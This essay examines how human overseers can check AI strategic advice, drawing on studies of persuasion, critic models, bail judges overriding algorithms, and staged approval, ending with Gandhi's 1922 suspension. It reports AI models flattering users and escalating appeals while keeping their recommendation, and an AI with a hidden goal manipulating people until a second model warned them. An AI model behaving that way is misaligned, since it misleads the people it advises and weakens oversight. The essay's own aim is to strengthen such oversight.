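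Questioning the adviser may not help either. "GenAI as a Power Persuader", a working paper by Kate Kellogg, Steven Randazzo, Hila Lifshitz and others, follows 72 Boston Consulting Group consultants who used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment, and who tried to check its answers (described in Walsh, *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*). Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives the number of consultants as 244, probably by also counting participants who didn't challenge the model.

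When the consultants asked for justification, GPT-4 first added statistics that supported its original conclusion. If they persisted, it apologised and flattered them without changing its recommendation. When they challenged it further, it used a wider mix of appeals to its own credibility, to logic and to its rapport with them.

Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, points out that the study used the 2023 version of GPT-4 and that the task may not have had a correct answer. A business student might also defend a recommendation when a professor attacked it. These points are fair. An adviser with a good plan whose costs come early should defend it, since many sensible people will attack it. But the defence isn't evidence that the plan is good if the adviser would have defended a bad plan just as hard. A model that backed down at every challenge would be no more useful, because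 it would abandon good plans as readily as bad ones.

### Asking for the opposite case

A strong case for a plan is evidence that the plan is good only if good plans get strong cases more often than bad plans do. In terms of odds,

$$\frac{P(\text{good}\mid\text{strong case})}{P(\text{bad}\mid\text{strong case})}=\frac{P(\text{good})}{P(\text{bad})}\times\frac{P(\text{strong case}\mid\text{good})}{P(\text{strong case}\mid\text{bad})}.$$

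Suppose a third of the plans that reach an overseer are good. A human strategist can make a strong case for 80 percent of the good plans and 20 percent of the bad ones. A strong case from this person raises the chance that the plan is good from 33 to 67 percent, because good plans are four times as likely as bad ones to get one. Now suppose an AI can make a strong case for 95 percent of good plans and 90 percent of bad ones. Its strong case raises the chance to only about 35 percent, even if it is better written than the human's.

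When a plan starts with losses, the likely mistake is to let the adviser's eloquence outweigh them. The losses are certain and the base rate of success is modest, so the case for going ahead has to add information, which can come from facts the adviser doesn't control. If a union's adviser reports that the employer has only three weeks of stock in its warehouses, someone can count the stock, and the count doesn't depend on how well the adviser writes.

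The overseer can test how much weight the adviser's argument deserves by asking for the opposite case. The adviser writes the best case for the plan and the best case against it in two fresh conversations, with the same documents and word limit. Someone who doesn't know which option the adviser recommended then reads both. If that person finds them equally convincing, the quality of the original argument was no reason to approve the plan, and the overseer should go back to the base rate. If one in three such plans succeeds, this plan still has a one in three chance, not even odds.

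The two cases also help show what the disagreement depends on. Suppose a company is considering withdrawing its best-selling product before the replacement is ready. The adviser predicts in the case for withdrawal that customers will wait, and in the case against that they will go to a competitor, citing the same customer survey for both. The survey evidently can't settle the question, but a trial in one region might. A second model should also write both cases, because the adviser may argue less well for the side it didn't recommend.

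There is limited evidence that reading both cases helps. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied people who judged a model's answers to hard questions about law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. The 192 participants in the first study knew that the model was usually but not always right. Its initial answers were right 75 percent of the time. After talking to the model, participants were right 71 percent of the time, so they would have done better by accepting its initial answers.

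Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This didn't significantly improve their overall accuracy, but they moved less towards the model's answer and did better when that answer was wrong. The second finding came from an exploratory analysis and needs repeating. Reading both sides also made people's stated probabilities less accurate, partly because deferring to a model that is usually right improves calibration. Deferring would help less with an adviser whose plans usually fail, which is where an overseer most needs help. The questions also had known answers, unlike strategic plans, so the results may not apply to them.

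More research by the judge does not reliably solve this problem. In a second study, 106 freelancers saw GPT-4's answers and then spent about 20 minutes per question checking them online. They became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. Half of them also had a list of questions to research, written by GPT-4, but they did no better than the others. An overseer who already leans towards a plan can likewise spend a day checking it and become more confident in a mistake, particularly if the adviser suggested what to check.

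The overseer also cannot rely on the model's written reasoning to show how it reached its advice. Payne notes that a model's stated reasons might only be justifications after the fact. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 wrote that its position was getting worse but still held back. The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* describes ways oversight could degrade as models become more capable.

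### Checks on the adviser

The most useful check is the AI's record of forecasts in the same field as the plan, scored against what happened. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If an event happens a third of the time, someone who always forecasts one in three will score about 0.22. An adviser that can't beat this score is forecasting no better than someone who knows only the base rate.

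A short forecasting record is weak evidence of an adviser's skill. If the adviser's average score is 0.04 better than the base rate's, and the difference varies across questions with a standard deviation of 0.2, it would take about 100 questions to distinguish that lead from luck with reasonable confidence. Strategic outcomes arrive far too slowly for that, and the developer may replace the model before they do. The adviser should therefore forecast smaller events that will be settled in weeks, such as customer orders or attendance at a march. These events must happen after the model's training data ends, or the score may measure memory.

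Forecasts can be good on average but fail in the cases that matter most, as some did in Payne's deadline games. The overseer should check separately how the adviser did in unusual situations. Skill at forecasting also doesn't guarantee skill at planning, so a model might predict strikes very well but be unable to work out how to win one.

The overseer can run the framing check in an afternoon by asking the model the same question several times, changing the wording but not the facts. One version might describe a plan as keeping 70 percent of revenue and another as losing 30 percent. Others might list the options in a different order or leave out which one the board prefers. If the model recommends the plan in nine of ten runs when told the board favours it, but in only three of ten when it isn't told, the recommendation mostly reflects the board's view.

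GPT-5.2's results are a good reason to include deadlines in this check, but a real deadline can change which plan is best. A fair test would therefore mark the request as urgent without changing the actual timetable. The overseer could separately ask what the adviser would recommend if the deadline moved by six months. If the early losses make sense only under a deadline that somebody could easily extend, extending it may be better than approving or rejecting the plan.

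A second model can also act as a critic. Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Wardens* with 120 people who made decisions after talking to an AI. In half of the conversations, the AI had a hidden goal and tried to steer the person towards a bad choice. It succeeded 65.4 percent of the time. For some participants, a second model read the conversation and privately warned them when it suspected manipulation, and the AI's success rate fell to 30.4 percent.

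In one task, which closely resembled the overseer's problem, participants chose between a bold and a safe business strategy to present to a board. The manipulative AI pushed the bold one although the data suggested a worse payoff. The critic, a weaker model than the one it was checking, cut the manipulative AI's success by 38 percentage points. In simulations where AI models replaced the human participants, a weak critic reduced manipulation almost as much as a strong one. The rate fell from 34.7 percent to 13.5 percent with the weak critic and to 10.8 percent with the strong one.

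The critic also did some harm. When the adviser was honest, it reduced the share of people who made the right choice by an average of 8.6 percentage points. In an investment task, it reinforced some people's wish to avoid the worst outcome and described honest advice about the best expected return as possible manipulation. A critic like this would encourage false vetoes of early-cost plans, because following honest advice in favour of such a plan also means accepting a visible risk for a better expected result. In the board task, however, the critic moved people towards the better choice when the adviser was honest.

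A critic's value depends on how often the adviser is misleading. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the results with human participants imply that the critic helps on balance when more than about 20 percent of advisers have a hidden goal. At that rate, its 35-point benefit with misleading advisers offsets its 8.6-point harm with honest ones. In the simulations, where the critic did more harm to honest advice, the figure is about 40 percent. These are rough numbers from short tasks, and an honest adviser can also be wrong. But they suggest that an overseer with a trustworthy adviser could make worse decisions by adding a critic prone to false alarms.

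A better critic would have to look for mistakes in both the plan and the case for waiting. It could list the claims in each that it can't confirm. Walsh's article recommends checking facts outside the chat, and the critic should do the same, using the written plan and the original documents without reading the adviser's replies to objections.

A critic model from another company is more independent of the adviser, but perhaps not by much. Payne's three models came from three different companies and behaved differently in other ways, yet none offered a concession. If a critic shares the adviser's blind spots, its agreement adds little, so at least one person should write down the options that neither model mentioned.

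## How well people do when they overrule machine advice

An overseer who vetoes an AI's plan is trusting their own judgement over the AI's. The overseer's judgement is harder to test, because a vetoed plan isn't carried out and so there are no results to show whether the veto was right.

Suppose an overseer reviews 100 plans, approves 60 and vetoes 40. Of the approved plans, 36 beat the alternative. The overseer will only ever see the outcomes of those 60 plans, which are consistent with the vetoes being either mostly right or mostly wrong.

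| | Approved plans that beat the alternative | Vetoed plans that would have beaten it |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer judges well | 36 of 60 | 8 of 40 |
| The overseer judges badly | 36 of 60 | 30 of 40 |

In the first row, the vetoes stopped 32 bad plans and 8 good ones. In the second row, 66 of the 100 plans were good, so an overseer who approved 60 at random would have picked about 40 good ones and done better than this overseer did. This is the selective labels problem, and studying the 60 approved plans more carefully won't solve it.

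A second overseer who approves every plan could help estimate how many of the first overseer's vetoes were wrong. Suppose each overseer receives 100 plans, drawn at random from 200 similar ones, and the first approves 60 and vetoes 40. If 52 of the second overseer's plans beat the alternative, about 52 of the first overseer's plans probably would too. Since 36 of those were among the plans the first overseer approved, about 16 of the 40 vetoes were wrong. With so few plans, chance could shift that estimate by about 14 in either direction, so the method needs many cases.

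### Bail judges and an algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 bail decisions by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020. For each defendant, the judge received a report with risk scores and an algorithm's recommendation to release or detain the person before trial. By law, judges could consider only the risk that the defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again. Judges detained 12 percent of the defendants the algorithm would have released, and released 54 percent of those it would have detained.

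A strict judge may see less misconduct than a lenient one simply by releasing fewer people. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80 percent of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct would have occurred if the court had released the 80 percent with the lowest risk scores. A judge who ranked defendants in the same order as the algorithm would tie with it, even if the judge was stricter.

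Some of those low-scoring defendants had been in jail, so nobody knew how they would have behaved. The researchers could estimate this because the court's shift rota assigned similar defendants to different judges more or less at random. When a judge releases nearly everybody, the misconduct rate among those released is close to the rate for the whole group, as with the second overseer above. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, then extended the line to a release rate of 100 percent. This gave an estimated misconduct rate of 14.7 percent if the court had released everyone. They did the same for groups below different risk scores to estimate how the algorithm would have done at each release rate. Without the rota, they could only have guessed at the missing outcomes, and their estimate of the share of judges who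 did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0 to 98 percent, depending on the guess.

In one study of decisions about releasing defendants, an estimated 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10 percent did better. About 69 percent of the judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random, though this figure has a standard error of 14 points. On average, the overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent.

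In the published figures, judges released 83 percent of defendants, and 15.9 percent of those released committed misconduct. If the rate would have been 14.7 percent had all defendants been released, the implied rate for those detained is only about 9 percent. The margin of error is wide enough that the two groups may have been equally risky, but there is no sign that the judges were jailing the more dangerous group.

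Angelova and colleagues tested whether the judges were pursuing another goal, such as preventing violent crime even if more people missed court dates. The results barely changed when the researchers counted only violent arrests, or when they weighted each offence by its cost to society. The judges who beat the algorithm on accuracy also tended to treat white and non-white defendants more equally, so the others weren't giving up accuracy for fairness.

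The 90 percent figure still shouldn't be applied to strategy. The city had tested its algorithm on local defendants and updated it several times, while an AI adviser with a one-off plan has no comparable record. The judges usually decided from the report, before a hearing that lasted under five minutes, and an overseer with a week and a staff may do better. The figure also covers lenient overrides as well as harsh ones, so it doesn't measure vetoes alone. The judges' mistakes are more likely than the figure to apply to strategy, because they come from habits that overseers may share.

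### What the better judges did differently

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others. Experience, political party and having a law degree didn't predict which judges did better, though former police officers were less likely to. The differences in skill seem to have been real, because a judge's results in the first half of their cases predicted their results in the second half fairly well. But the estimates for individual judges were noisy, so comparisons between better and weaker judges are only suggestive.

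The better and weaker judges used the facts behind the risk scores in much the same way, but they differed in how they used facts the algorithm didn't have. In a survey that 28 judges answered, the better ones gave more weight to mental health, drug use and ability to pay, and less to race. Court records show that weaker judges were less willing to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although neither fact predicted much.

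The weaker judges were also inconsistent. The researchers built a model that imitated these judges' usual decisions from the facts behind the scores, and it did better than the judges. An overseer can check for the same problem by writing down the reason for a veto and applying it to the last ten plans they approved. If "we can't afford to lose revenue this year" would have ruled out four of them, something else probably prompted the veto.

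Recent disasters also strongly affected the weaker judges. After hearing the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, they released 5.6 percentage points fewer of their other defendants over the next four shifts, although those people had nothing to do with the crime. The better judges hardly reacted. Across all judges, the extra strictness did not measurably reduce misconduct, and release rates were back to normal by the fourth shift. An overseer who has just read about a rival's failed gamble could make the same mistake, and can guard against it by waiting a week before issuing a veto that isn't urgent.

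Fear of blame may explain some overrides. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 40 percent in marginal cases. Albright suggests that the recommendation shielded judges from blame, because a judge whose released defendant commits a violent crime can say that the algorithm recommended leniency. An AI's recommendation might similarly protect an overseer who approves a plan whose downsides come early. This would prevent some vetoes of sound plans, but it would also protect overseers who approve plans carelessly.

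### Finding out what vetoes cost

Few overseers have a rota that randomly assigns similar plans to different people. Those without one can still learn something about their vetoes in four ways, all of which have drawbacks.

The easiest way to check vetoes is to record a forecast with each one, which takes perhaps half an hour per plan. The overseer writes down what they expect the plan would have done and what they expect to happen without it. Only the second forecast can be scored, so this won't show whether the plan would have worked, but it can still test the reason for the veto. If a company rejects a plan to withdraw its main product because "sales will hold up for two more years", and sales fall by a third within one, the case for the veto was wrong.

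An overseer can also follow similar plans that other people carried out. The American delay in approving oxaliplatin, for example, was visible because other countries had approved it earlier. Such comparisons take research time and may mislead, since a competitor may have gone ahead because it had more cash or a better product. On the day of the veto, before anyone knows the results, the overseer should list the organisations to follow. Otherwise it is too easy to remember only the one that went bankrupt and conclude that the veto was right.

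Small trials give direct evidence, but the people in them bear real losses, and competitors may notice. A trial that ends too early will measure only the losses. Trials also suit some plans much better than others. A company can test withdrawing a product in one region, but a strike by 5 percent of the workforce tests very little, because the employer can easily replace the strikers.

The last remedy is to review a random sample of vetoes. In the mild version, a new panel judges the plans without knowing the original verdict. If the panel approves half of them, the verdicts depend heavily on who is reviewing. This takes staff time and adds more opinions, but doesn't show how the plans would have turned out. In the strong version, the overseer carries out a few vetoed plans chosen by lottery, which produces real outcomes, but slowly. With 40 vetoes a year and a one in ten chance of each plan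 being carried out, there would be about 20 outcomes after five years. If 8 of those plans beat the alternative, the true share of false vetoes could be anywhere from about 22 to 61 percent.

The strong version also means imposing losses on people for the sake of a plan the overseer thinks is bad. That may be acceptable for a pricing experiment but would be indefensible for a protest campaign that might end in a massacre. The lottery therefore has to leave out the highest-stakes vetoes, and its results don't cover them.

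### When people and AI decide together

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, on tasks from diagnosing disease to spotting fake reviews. On average, people with AI help did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

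When people were better than the AI, the two together beat people alone by 0.46 on average, but when the AI was better, they did 0.54 worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues discuss one team that used the same set-up for different tasks. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the combination 69 percent. When it was identifying birds, people scored 81 percent, the AI 73 percent and the combination 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. If so, a veto from somebody who knows the field well deserves much more weight than one from a general manager. The Kenyan business owners' results fit this, since the same assistant seemed to help those who were already doing well and hurt the rest.

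These experiments used older AI systems, and most gave participants little chance to learn. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the same 74 papers and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. Without this feedback, human–AI combinations did 0.17 worse than the better partner alone. With it, they did 0.12 better. When the AI explained its answers, combinations did 0.31 worse without feedback and 0.30 better with it. The evidence is tentative, because none of the experiments varied feedback at random and the margins of error are wide. But it makes sense that explanations help only people who have had a chance to find out when the explanations are wrong.

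Strategy is a bad setting for this kind of learning. According to the paper, late or noisy feedback blocks learning. An overseer's feedback is both late and noisy, and it comes only from the advice they approve.

### Letting someone else break the tie

Another approach is to not have the overseer judge the AI's advice. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested a procedure called the hybrid confirmation tree, in which a person and an AI judge the same case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. Otherwise, a second person who has seen neither answer decides.

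The researchers applied this rule to more than 41,000 existing decisions in 10 datasets on topics including skin cancer, fake videos and predictions of rearrest. It was right 4.45 percentage points more often than people who decided after receiving the AI's advice. The difference came from how people handled disagreement. People who initially disagreed with the AI when it was right switched to its answer only 34 percent of the time. An independent tiebreaker agreed with the AI in 71 percent of such cases.

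The tree did worse when the AI was wrong. Tiebreakers rejected the AI's mistakes 47 percent of the time, while people who had already formed the right view stuck to it 80 percent of the time. The tree did better overall because the AI was right in 77 percent of cases. The tree needed a second person in 20 to 49 percent of cases, depending on the dataset.

If each person is right with probability $p$, the AI is right with probability $q$, and their mistakes are independent, the tree is right with probability

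$$pq + p^2(1-q) + pq(1-p).$$

With $p = 0.7$ and $q = 0.8$, this comes to about 83 percent, better than the person or the AI alone. If people are right 60 percent of the time and the AI only 40 percent, it comes to 55 percent, worse than the person alone. An overseer shouldn't use the tree until there is some evidence that the AI's judgement is good in that field.

The two people's judgments are also less likely to be independent when a plan has early losses, because two cautious managers will probably dislike the same visible losses. If the tiebreaker always makes the same mistakes as the first person, the tree gives the same verdict as the first person alone, for twice the human effort. The tiebreaker should therefore be someone with different experience, and preferably someone who won't take the blame if the first year goes badly. An AI that wrote a plan will usually favour it, so it would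 be better to get the AI's vote by giving the written plan and the alternative to a model that produced neither.

Forming a view before seeing the AI's isn't enough for the overseer. *AI‑augmented decision‑making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which people decided whether two photographs showed the same man. The AI was right 92.5 percent of the time. Across the experiments, delaying the AI's input tended to make people rely on it less, so they avoided some of its mistakes but also rejected more of its correct advice. Overall accuracy didn't significantly change.

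In the final experiment, 86 people answered first and saw the AI's answer only if it disagreed with theirs. They kept their own answer 41 percent of the time when the AI was right and they were wrong, and 84 percent of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong. Across all pairs of photographs, people rejected correct advice slightly less often than when they saw the advice from the start, because they usually got the answer right by themselves and so never saw the AI's. But an overseer who is about to veto a plan already disagrees with the adviser, so the 41 percent is the more relevant figure. Writing down a first opinion is still worthwhile, as long as somebody else settles the disagreement.

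### Can people learn to recognise a good move that looks bad?

If overseers veto good plans because they don't understand them, training might help. The closest test comes from chess. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues extracted concepts from the internal calculations of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. They kept the concepts that seemed both new to human players and teachable. Some of the resulting moves broke principles that chess players learn early, much as Move 37 had surprised Go professionals.

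Four chess grandmasters tried to solve puzzles based on concepts drawn from AlphaZero, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Their individual scores rose from 0 to 42 percent, 33 to 58, 25 to 42 and 38 to 44. So even players at this level could learn something from the machine in a short time.

The samples are small, though. The percentages are consistent with 12 puzzles per round for three of the players and 16 for the fourth, who would then have improved by one puzzle. Practice or easier puzzles could explain part of the gains. The paper also describes players overthinking positions and a case in which the teaching failed.

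People may be able to learn only part of a machine's skill this way. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different program that plays at grandmaster level. They detected human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 percent accuracy in the early stages of its processing, but only 50 to 65 percent in the later stages, which contribute more to its strength. Schut and colleagues had selected for teachable concepts, so their results provide little evidence about whether people can learn the others.

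A larger problem for overseers is that AlphaZero's move counted as the right answer in the puzzles. That is reasonable in chess, where the program is far stronger than any human. But a player who just learned to prefer strange moves might also have scored better, and an overseer trained this way could learn to approve any bold plan. Training for overseers would have to include strange plans that failed as well as ones that worked.

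Overseers could practise on historical cases, which allow the quick feedback that real strategy lacks. A trainer could take 40 campaigns from the Major Episodes of Contention dataset, choosing little-known ones because people would recognise famous cases such as Birmingham. The trainer would remove the names and endings, ask the overseer for the probability that each campaign succeeded, and reveal the true outcome after each answer. The trainer could then check whether the overseer's forecasts were more accurate than predicting the base rate every time. Nobody knows how well skill at this exercise would carry over to live decisions, where the facts are less tidy and the overseer's own job may be at stake.

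An organisation can also score overseers on live decisions without selective labels. Before each verdict, the overseer and the adviser can both forecast events that will happen whether or not the plan goes ahead, such as a competitor's launch date or next quarter's interest rate. When their forecasts differ, someone later checks whose was closer. It would take about 100 disagreements to show that an overseer who was closer 60 percent of the time wasn't just lucky, and a busy organisation could collect those in a year or two. An overseer whose forecasts are usually further off than the adviser's should be slower to veto a plan when the veto depends on the same sort of forecast.

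## Setting the bar for a veto, and approving in stages

By now the overseer has a written plan, a base rate, a view of how the early losses could pay off and some idea of whose forecasts to trust. They still have to say yes, no or not yet. A short calculation can't settle the matter, but it makes the overseer state how likely success must be before the early losses are worth accepting. The rule is to approve the plan if

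$$p \times d \times B - C - q \times L$$

is greater than the value of the best alternative.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $p$ | The chance that the plan succeeds |
| $d$ | The discount for delay, meaning the fraction of its value that a benefit keeps when it comes later instead of today |
| $B$ | The benefit if the plan succeeds |
| $C$ | The early cost, which people pay whether or not the plan succeeds |
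| $q$ | The chance that the plan causes a loss nobody can undo |
| $L$ | The size of that loss |

The overseer has to value the alternative in the same way, including any chance that waiting brings the benefit anyway or ends in disaster.

### One veto rule in two decades

In an example with invented stakes, a campaign to remove a national leadership is worth 100 points if it succeeds, which takes three years. The early loss is 30 points, and the alternative is worth nothing. The overseer takes 10 percent off the benefit for each year of delay, so $d$ is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.729. For $p$, the overseer can use the success rates of nonviolent campaigns in Chenoweth's count.

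| Success rate used for $p$ | Discounted benefit, $p \times d \times B$ | Value after the early cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1990s, 65% | 47.4 | about +17 |
| 1900–2019, 51% | 37.2 | about +7 |
| Since 2010, 34% | 24.8 | about −5 |

The plan breaks even when $p$ is 30 ÷ 72.9, or about 0.41. An overseer who vetoed every plan like this would have lost about 17 points per plan in the 1990s and saved about 5 per plan after 2010, even though their level of caution had not changed. Someone who learned to be cautious or bold from the campaigns of their youth may therefore be applying a rule that no longer fits.

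The recent rate is uncertain, and its plausible range of roughly 22 to 46 percent includes the break-even point. Whether to veto the plan also depends on the discount rate. At $p = 0.34$, the plan is worth +4 to an overseer who doesn't discount, and it breaks even at a discount rate of about 4 percent a year. Two people who agree on every fact about the campaign can therefore disagree about the veto because one is more patient.

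The calculation also simplifies by treating the benefit as all or nothing. Sixteen percent of finished campaigns achieved a limited success. If a limited success were worth 40 points after three years, the chance of one would add almost 5 points to the plan's value and bring the recent figure close to zero.

These numbers don't need to be precise, because only their ratios matter. An overseer who can't put a point value on a new government may still be able to say that its benefits are about three times the early cost. But small adjustments add up. If an adviser raises $p$ from 0.34 to 0.39, increases the benefit by 10 percent and reduces the early cost by 10 percent, a plan worth −5 becomes one worth +4. The overseer should therefore write down $B$, $C$ and $d$ before seeing the adviser's estimate of $p$.

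### Losses nobody can undo

A 2 percent chance of losing 500 points lowers the plan's value by 10 points. At the century-long success rate of 51 percent, the value falls from about +7 to about −3. The chance of success needed to break even rises from 41 to 55 percent.

The verdict now depends on $q$, which nobody can measure well. With a loss of this size, the plan stops being worth approving once $q$ passes about 1.4 percent. An overseer would need records of hundreds of similar plans to tell a 1 percent risk from a 2 percent risk, but they can still check whether the estimate is roughly right. If an adviser puts the risk of mass killing in a national uprising at 2 percent, when the recorded rate for nonviolent uprisings is 23 percent, the adviser should explain the difference. At 23 percent, an irreversible loss of only about 31 points would cancel the plan's whole advantage.

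An overseer should weigh irreversible losses separately because they also take away later choices. A company can try something else after losing a year's profit, but not after going bankrupt. The risk also builds up across decisions. If an overseer approves 30 plans, each with an independent 2 percent chance of ruining the company, there is about a 45 percent chance that at least one of them will.

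Some overseers will prefer a fixed limit, such as refusing any plan with more than a 1 percent chance of mass killing, however large the benefit. This is a reasonable way to guard against an adviser that can always come up with a bigger $B$. But the limit has to apply to waiting as well. If both the plan and waiting exceed it, the overseer should usually choose the one less likely to end in disaster.

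### Rights, consent and disagreement

The calculation adds up gains and losses but ignores who receives them. A plan in which volunteers lose 30 points and then gain 100 gets the same score as one in which bystanders lose 30 and somebody else gains 100. The overseer should check who would bear the losses, and whether they have agreed to them, before doing the calculation. A larger benefit shouldn't make a plan acceptable if it needs nine-year-olds to go to jail.

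Giving extra weight to the harm a plan causes directly, like the $w$ in the drug example, can also change the verdict. With a weight of 1.5 on that harm, the plan's value at $p = 0.51$ falls from about +7 to about −8. If the weight isn't stated, it tends to get absorbed into a pessimistic estimate of $p$, where nobody can see it to dispute it.

Honest disagreement about $p$ is easier to handle. Suppose the adviser puts the chance of success at 60 percent and the overseer at 30. If their forecasting records are equally good, the average of 45 percent gives a value of about +3. If the overseer's record justifies twice the weight, the weighted average is 40 percent and the value is about −1. The overseer can also compare what each of them expects to see in the first three months. If their expectations differ, it may be worth funding those three months and no more.

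### Paying for the plan in stages

Suppose the campaign with a 34 percent chance of success can start small. The first stage uses 10 points. The campaign uses the remaining 20 only if the overseer sees an early sign, such as a police unit refusing an order. The sign appears in 80 percent of plans that would succeed and 30 percent of plans that would fail.

The steps are easier to follow with 100 such plans:

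1. Thirty-four of them would succeed if carried through, and 66 would fail.
2. The sign appears in about 27 of the 34 and about 20 of the 66, so 47 plans continue and 53 stop.
3. Of the 47 that continue, 27 succeed, which is 58 percent. Each has an expected benefit of about 42 points and a remaining cost of 20, so continuing is worth about +22.
4. Of the 53 without the sign, about 7 would have succeeded, which is 13 percent. Continuing would be worth about −11, so the overseer is right to stop.
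5. The value of one plan at the start is therefore $-10 + 0.47 \times 22.2$, or about +0.4.

Starting in stages raises the plan's value from about −5 to just above zero, because the overseer avoids committing 20 points to 53 plans, most of which weren't going to work. But 7 of the 34 good plans end early, and these are also false vetoes, even though the overseer approved the first stage.

The surplus is so small that the staged plan would have negative value if the sign appeared in more than about a third of failing plans. Growing crowds would be a poor sign to use, because crowds grew after the first killings in both Bahrain and Syria.

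The stages must also be able to change the decision, because waiting for a sign that can't change it only wastes time. At the 1990s success rate of 65 percent, a plan without the sign would still have about a 35 percent chance of success, and committing the last 20 points would still be worthwhile. An overseer who stopped anyway would reduce the plan's value from about +17 to +15.

### When stages make things worse

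A small start may be less likely to work than a full one. If a union strikes at one depot at a time, the employer can move work to the others. In the example, the staged plan loses its surplus if starting small lowers the chance of success from 34 to 33 percent. Some plans have no useful first stage, because early losses achieve nothing until enough people have accepted them.

Stopping can also leave people worse off. Volunteers may already have lost their jobs, and the opponent may punish them once the campaign is over. In the example, a stop loses only the first 10 points and the whole benefit. If each stop lost another 5 points, the staged plan would be worth about −2.

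The order of the stages matters when risks are irreversible. If the danger comes when the campaign first challenges the government, the overseer has already accepted it by the time any sign appears. If it comes in the second stage, stopping 53 plans out of 100 avoids about half of it. The overseer should therefore ask which stage carries the danger, and be suspicious of a low-stakes first stage that commits people to a high-stakes second one.

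An overseer who approves in stages also has to decide what will make them stop. They may leave this vague because they don't want to plan for failure at the start. The decision to stop can then depend heavily on one person's judgement, as it did when Gandhi called off India's non-cooperation movement in 1922.

### Chauri Chaura, 1922

In 1920 Gandhi began a national campaign of non-cooperation with British rule and promised self-rule within a year. By early 1922 the government had jailed most of the movement's other leaders. In his 1936 autobiography, Nehru gives an estimate of 30,000 prison sentences in two months. Gandhi's next step was a refusal to pay taxes, starting in Bardoli, a rural area of Gujarat whose people he thought the most peaceful in India. Other regions were preparing to follow.

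On 1 February he told the viceroy, Lord Reading, that the campaign would begin unless the government changed its policy. Three days later, in the village of Chauri Chaura, hundreds of miles away, police harassed stragglers from a procession and then fired on the crowd. When the police ran out of ammunition, the crowd set fire to their station and hacked to death the men who fled, killing more than 20 policemen in all.

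*The Collected Works of Mahatma Gandhi* (1966) records that on 10 February Gandhi asked the workers gathered at Bardoli whether to go ahead. All but three thought that a retreat would disgrace the country. Two days later, at Gandhi's urging, the Working Committee of the Indian National Congress suspended mass civil disobedience throughout India and told farmers to pay their taxes.

Gandhi had stopped twice before for the same reason, after riots in 1919 and again in November 1921, so his colleagues could have guessed that he might do so again. But they had no agreed level of violence to watch for. Gandhi wrote that he had expected some unintended violence and thought it pardonable, and the committee's resolution set no limit on it. The resolution allowed a restart only when the atmosphere was peaceful enough to "ensure the non-repetition" of such killings.

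That condition was nearly impossible to meet. If India had 250 districts, each with a 1 percent chance of a deadly riot in a given month, the chance of at least one riot that month would be about 92 percent. Nehru, then in prison, made the same objection, asking whether the movement had to train more than 300 million people in nonviolence before it could go forward.

He also saw that if one outbreak could end the campaign, the government could send agents to start one. Any stop rule has this serious fault if an opponent can cause the event that triggers it. For example, if a company promises to abandon its plan when a rival takes a tenth of its customers, the rival knows it only has to cut prices enough to win that many.

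Subhas Chandra Bose (1935), in *The Indian Struggle*, called the retreat a "national calamity". He thought conditions were very favourable and public enthusiasm was near its height, and he complained that Gandhi hadn't consulted representatives of the provinces. Bose was in prison with Chittaranjan Das, the Congress leader in Bengal, and described him as beside himself with anger and sorrow. Motilal Nehru, Jawaharlal's father, and Lajpat Rai, a leader from the Punjab, were also angry. Rai reportedly sent Gandhi a 70-page letter.

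Gandhi based his defence on more than one riot. In a letter to Jawaharlal Nehru on 19 February, he called the killings "the last straw", as he had already received reports of disorder from several cities. He wrote that the movement had enrolled 36,000 volunteers in Gorakhpur, the district that includes Chauri Chaura, and that fewer than 100 of them met the conditions of the Congress pledge. If that was even roughly right, it was a much better warning sign than the riot. The Congress could have counted the volunteers who met the conditions months earlier, an opponent couldn't easily have faked the count, and it measured the discipline that the plan relied on.

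Nehru later largely changed his mind. He wrote that the movement had been breaking down despite its apparent strength, with its experienced organisers in jail and unknown people, including government agents, running some local committees. If the campaign had continued, he thought, violence would have spread and the government would have crushed it brutally. He concluded that the suspension may have been right but Gandhi had handled it badly. He also thought it possible that the movement's frustrated energy contributed to the violence between Hindus and Muslims in the following years.

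Bose reports a rival explanation from semi-official circles. They claimed that the government had secretly prepared for the tax strike and already collected much of the next instalment, so Gandhi used Chauri Chaura as an excuse to avoid a defeat. Bose says people who knew Gandhi well would not accept this, and Gandhi's earlier suspensions also count against it. But nobody could rule it out from the decision alone, which is another reason to write down in advance the grounds for stopping.

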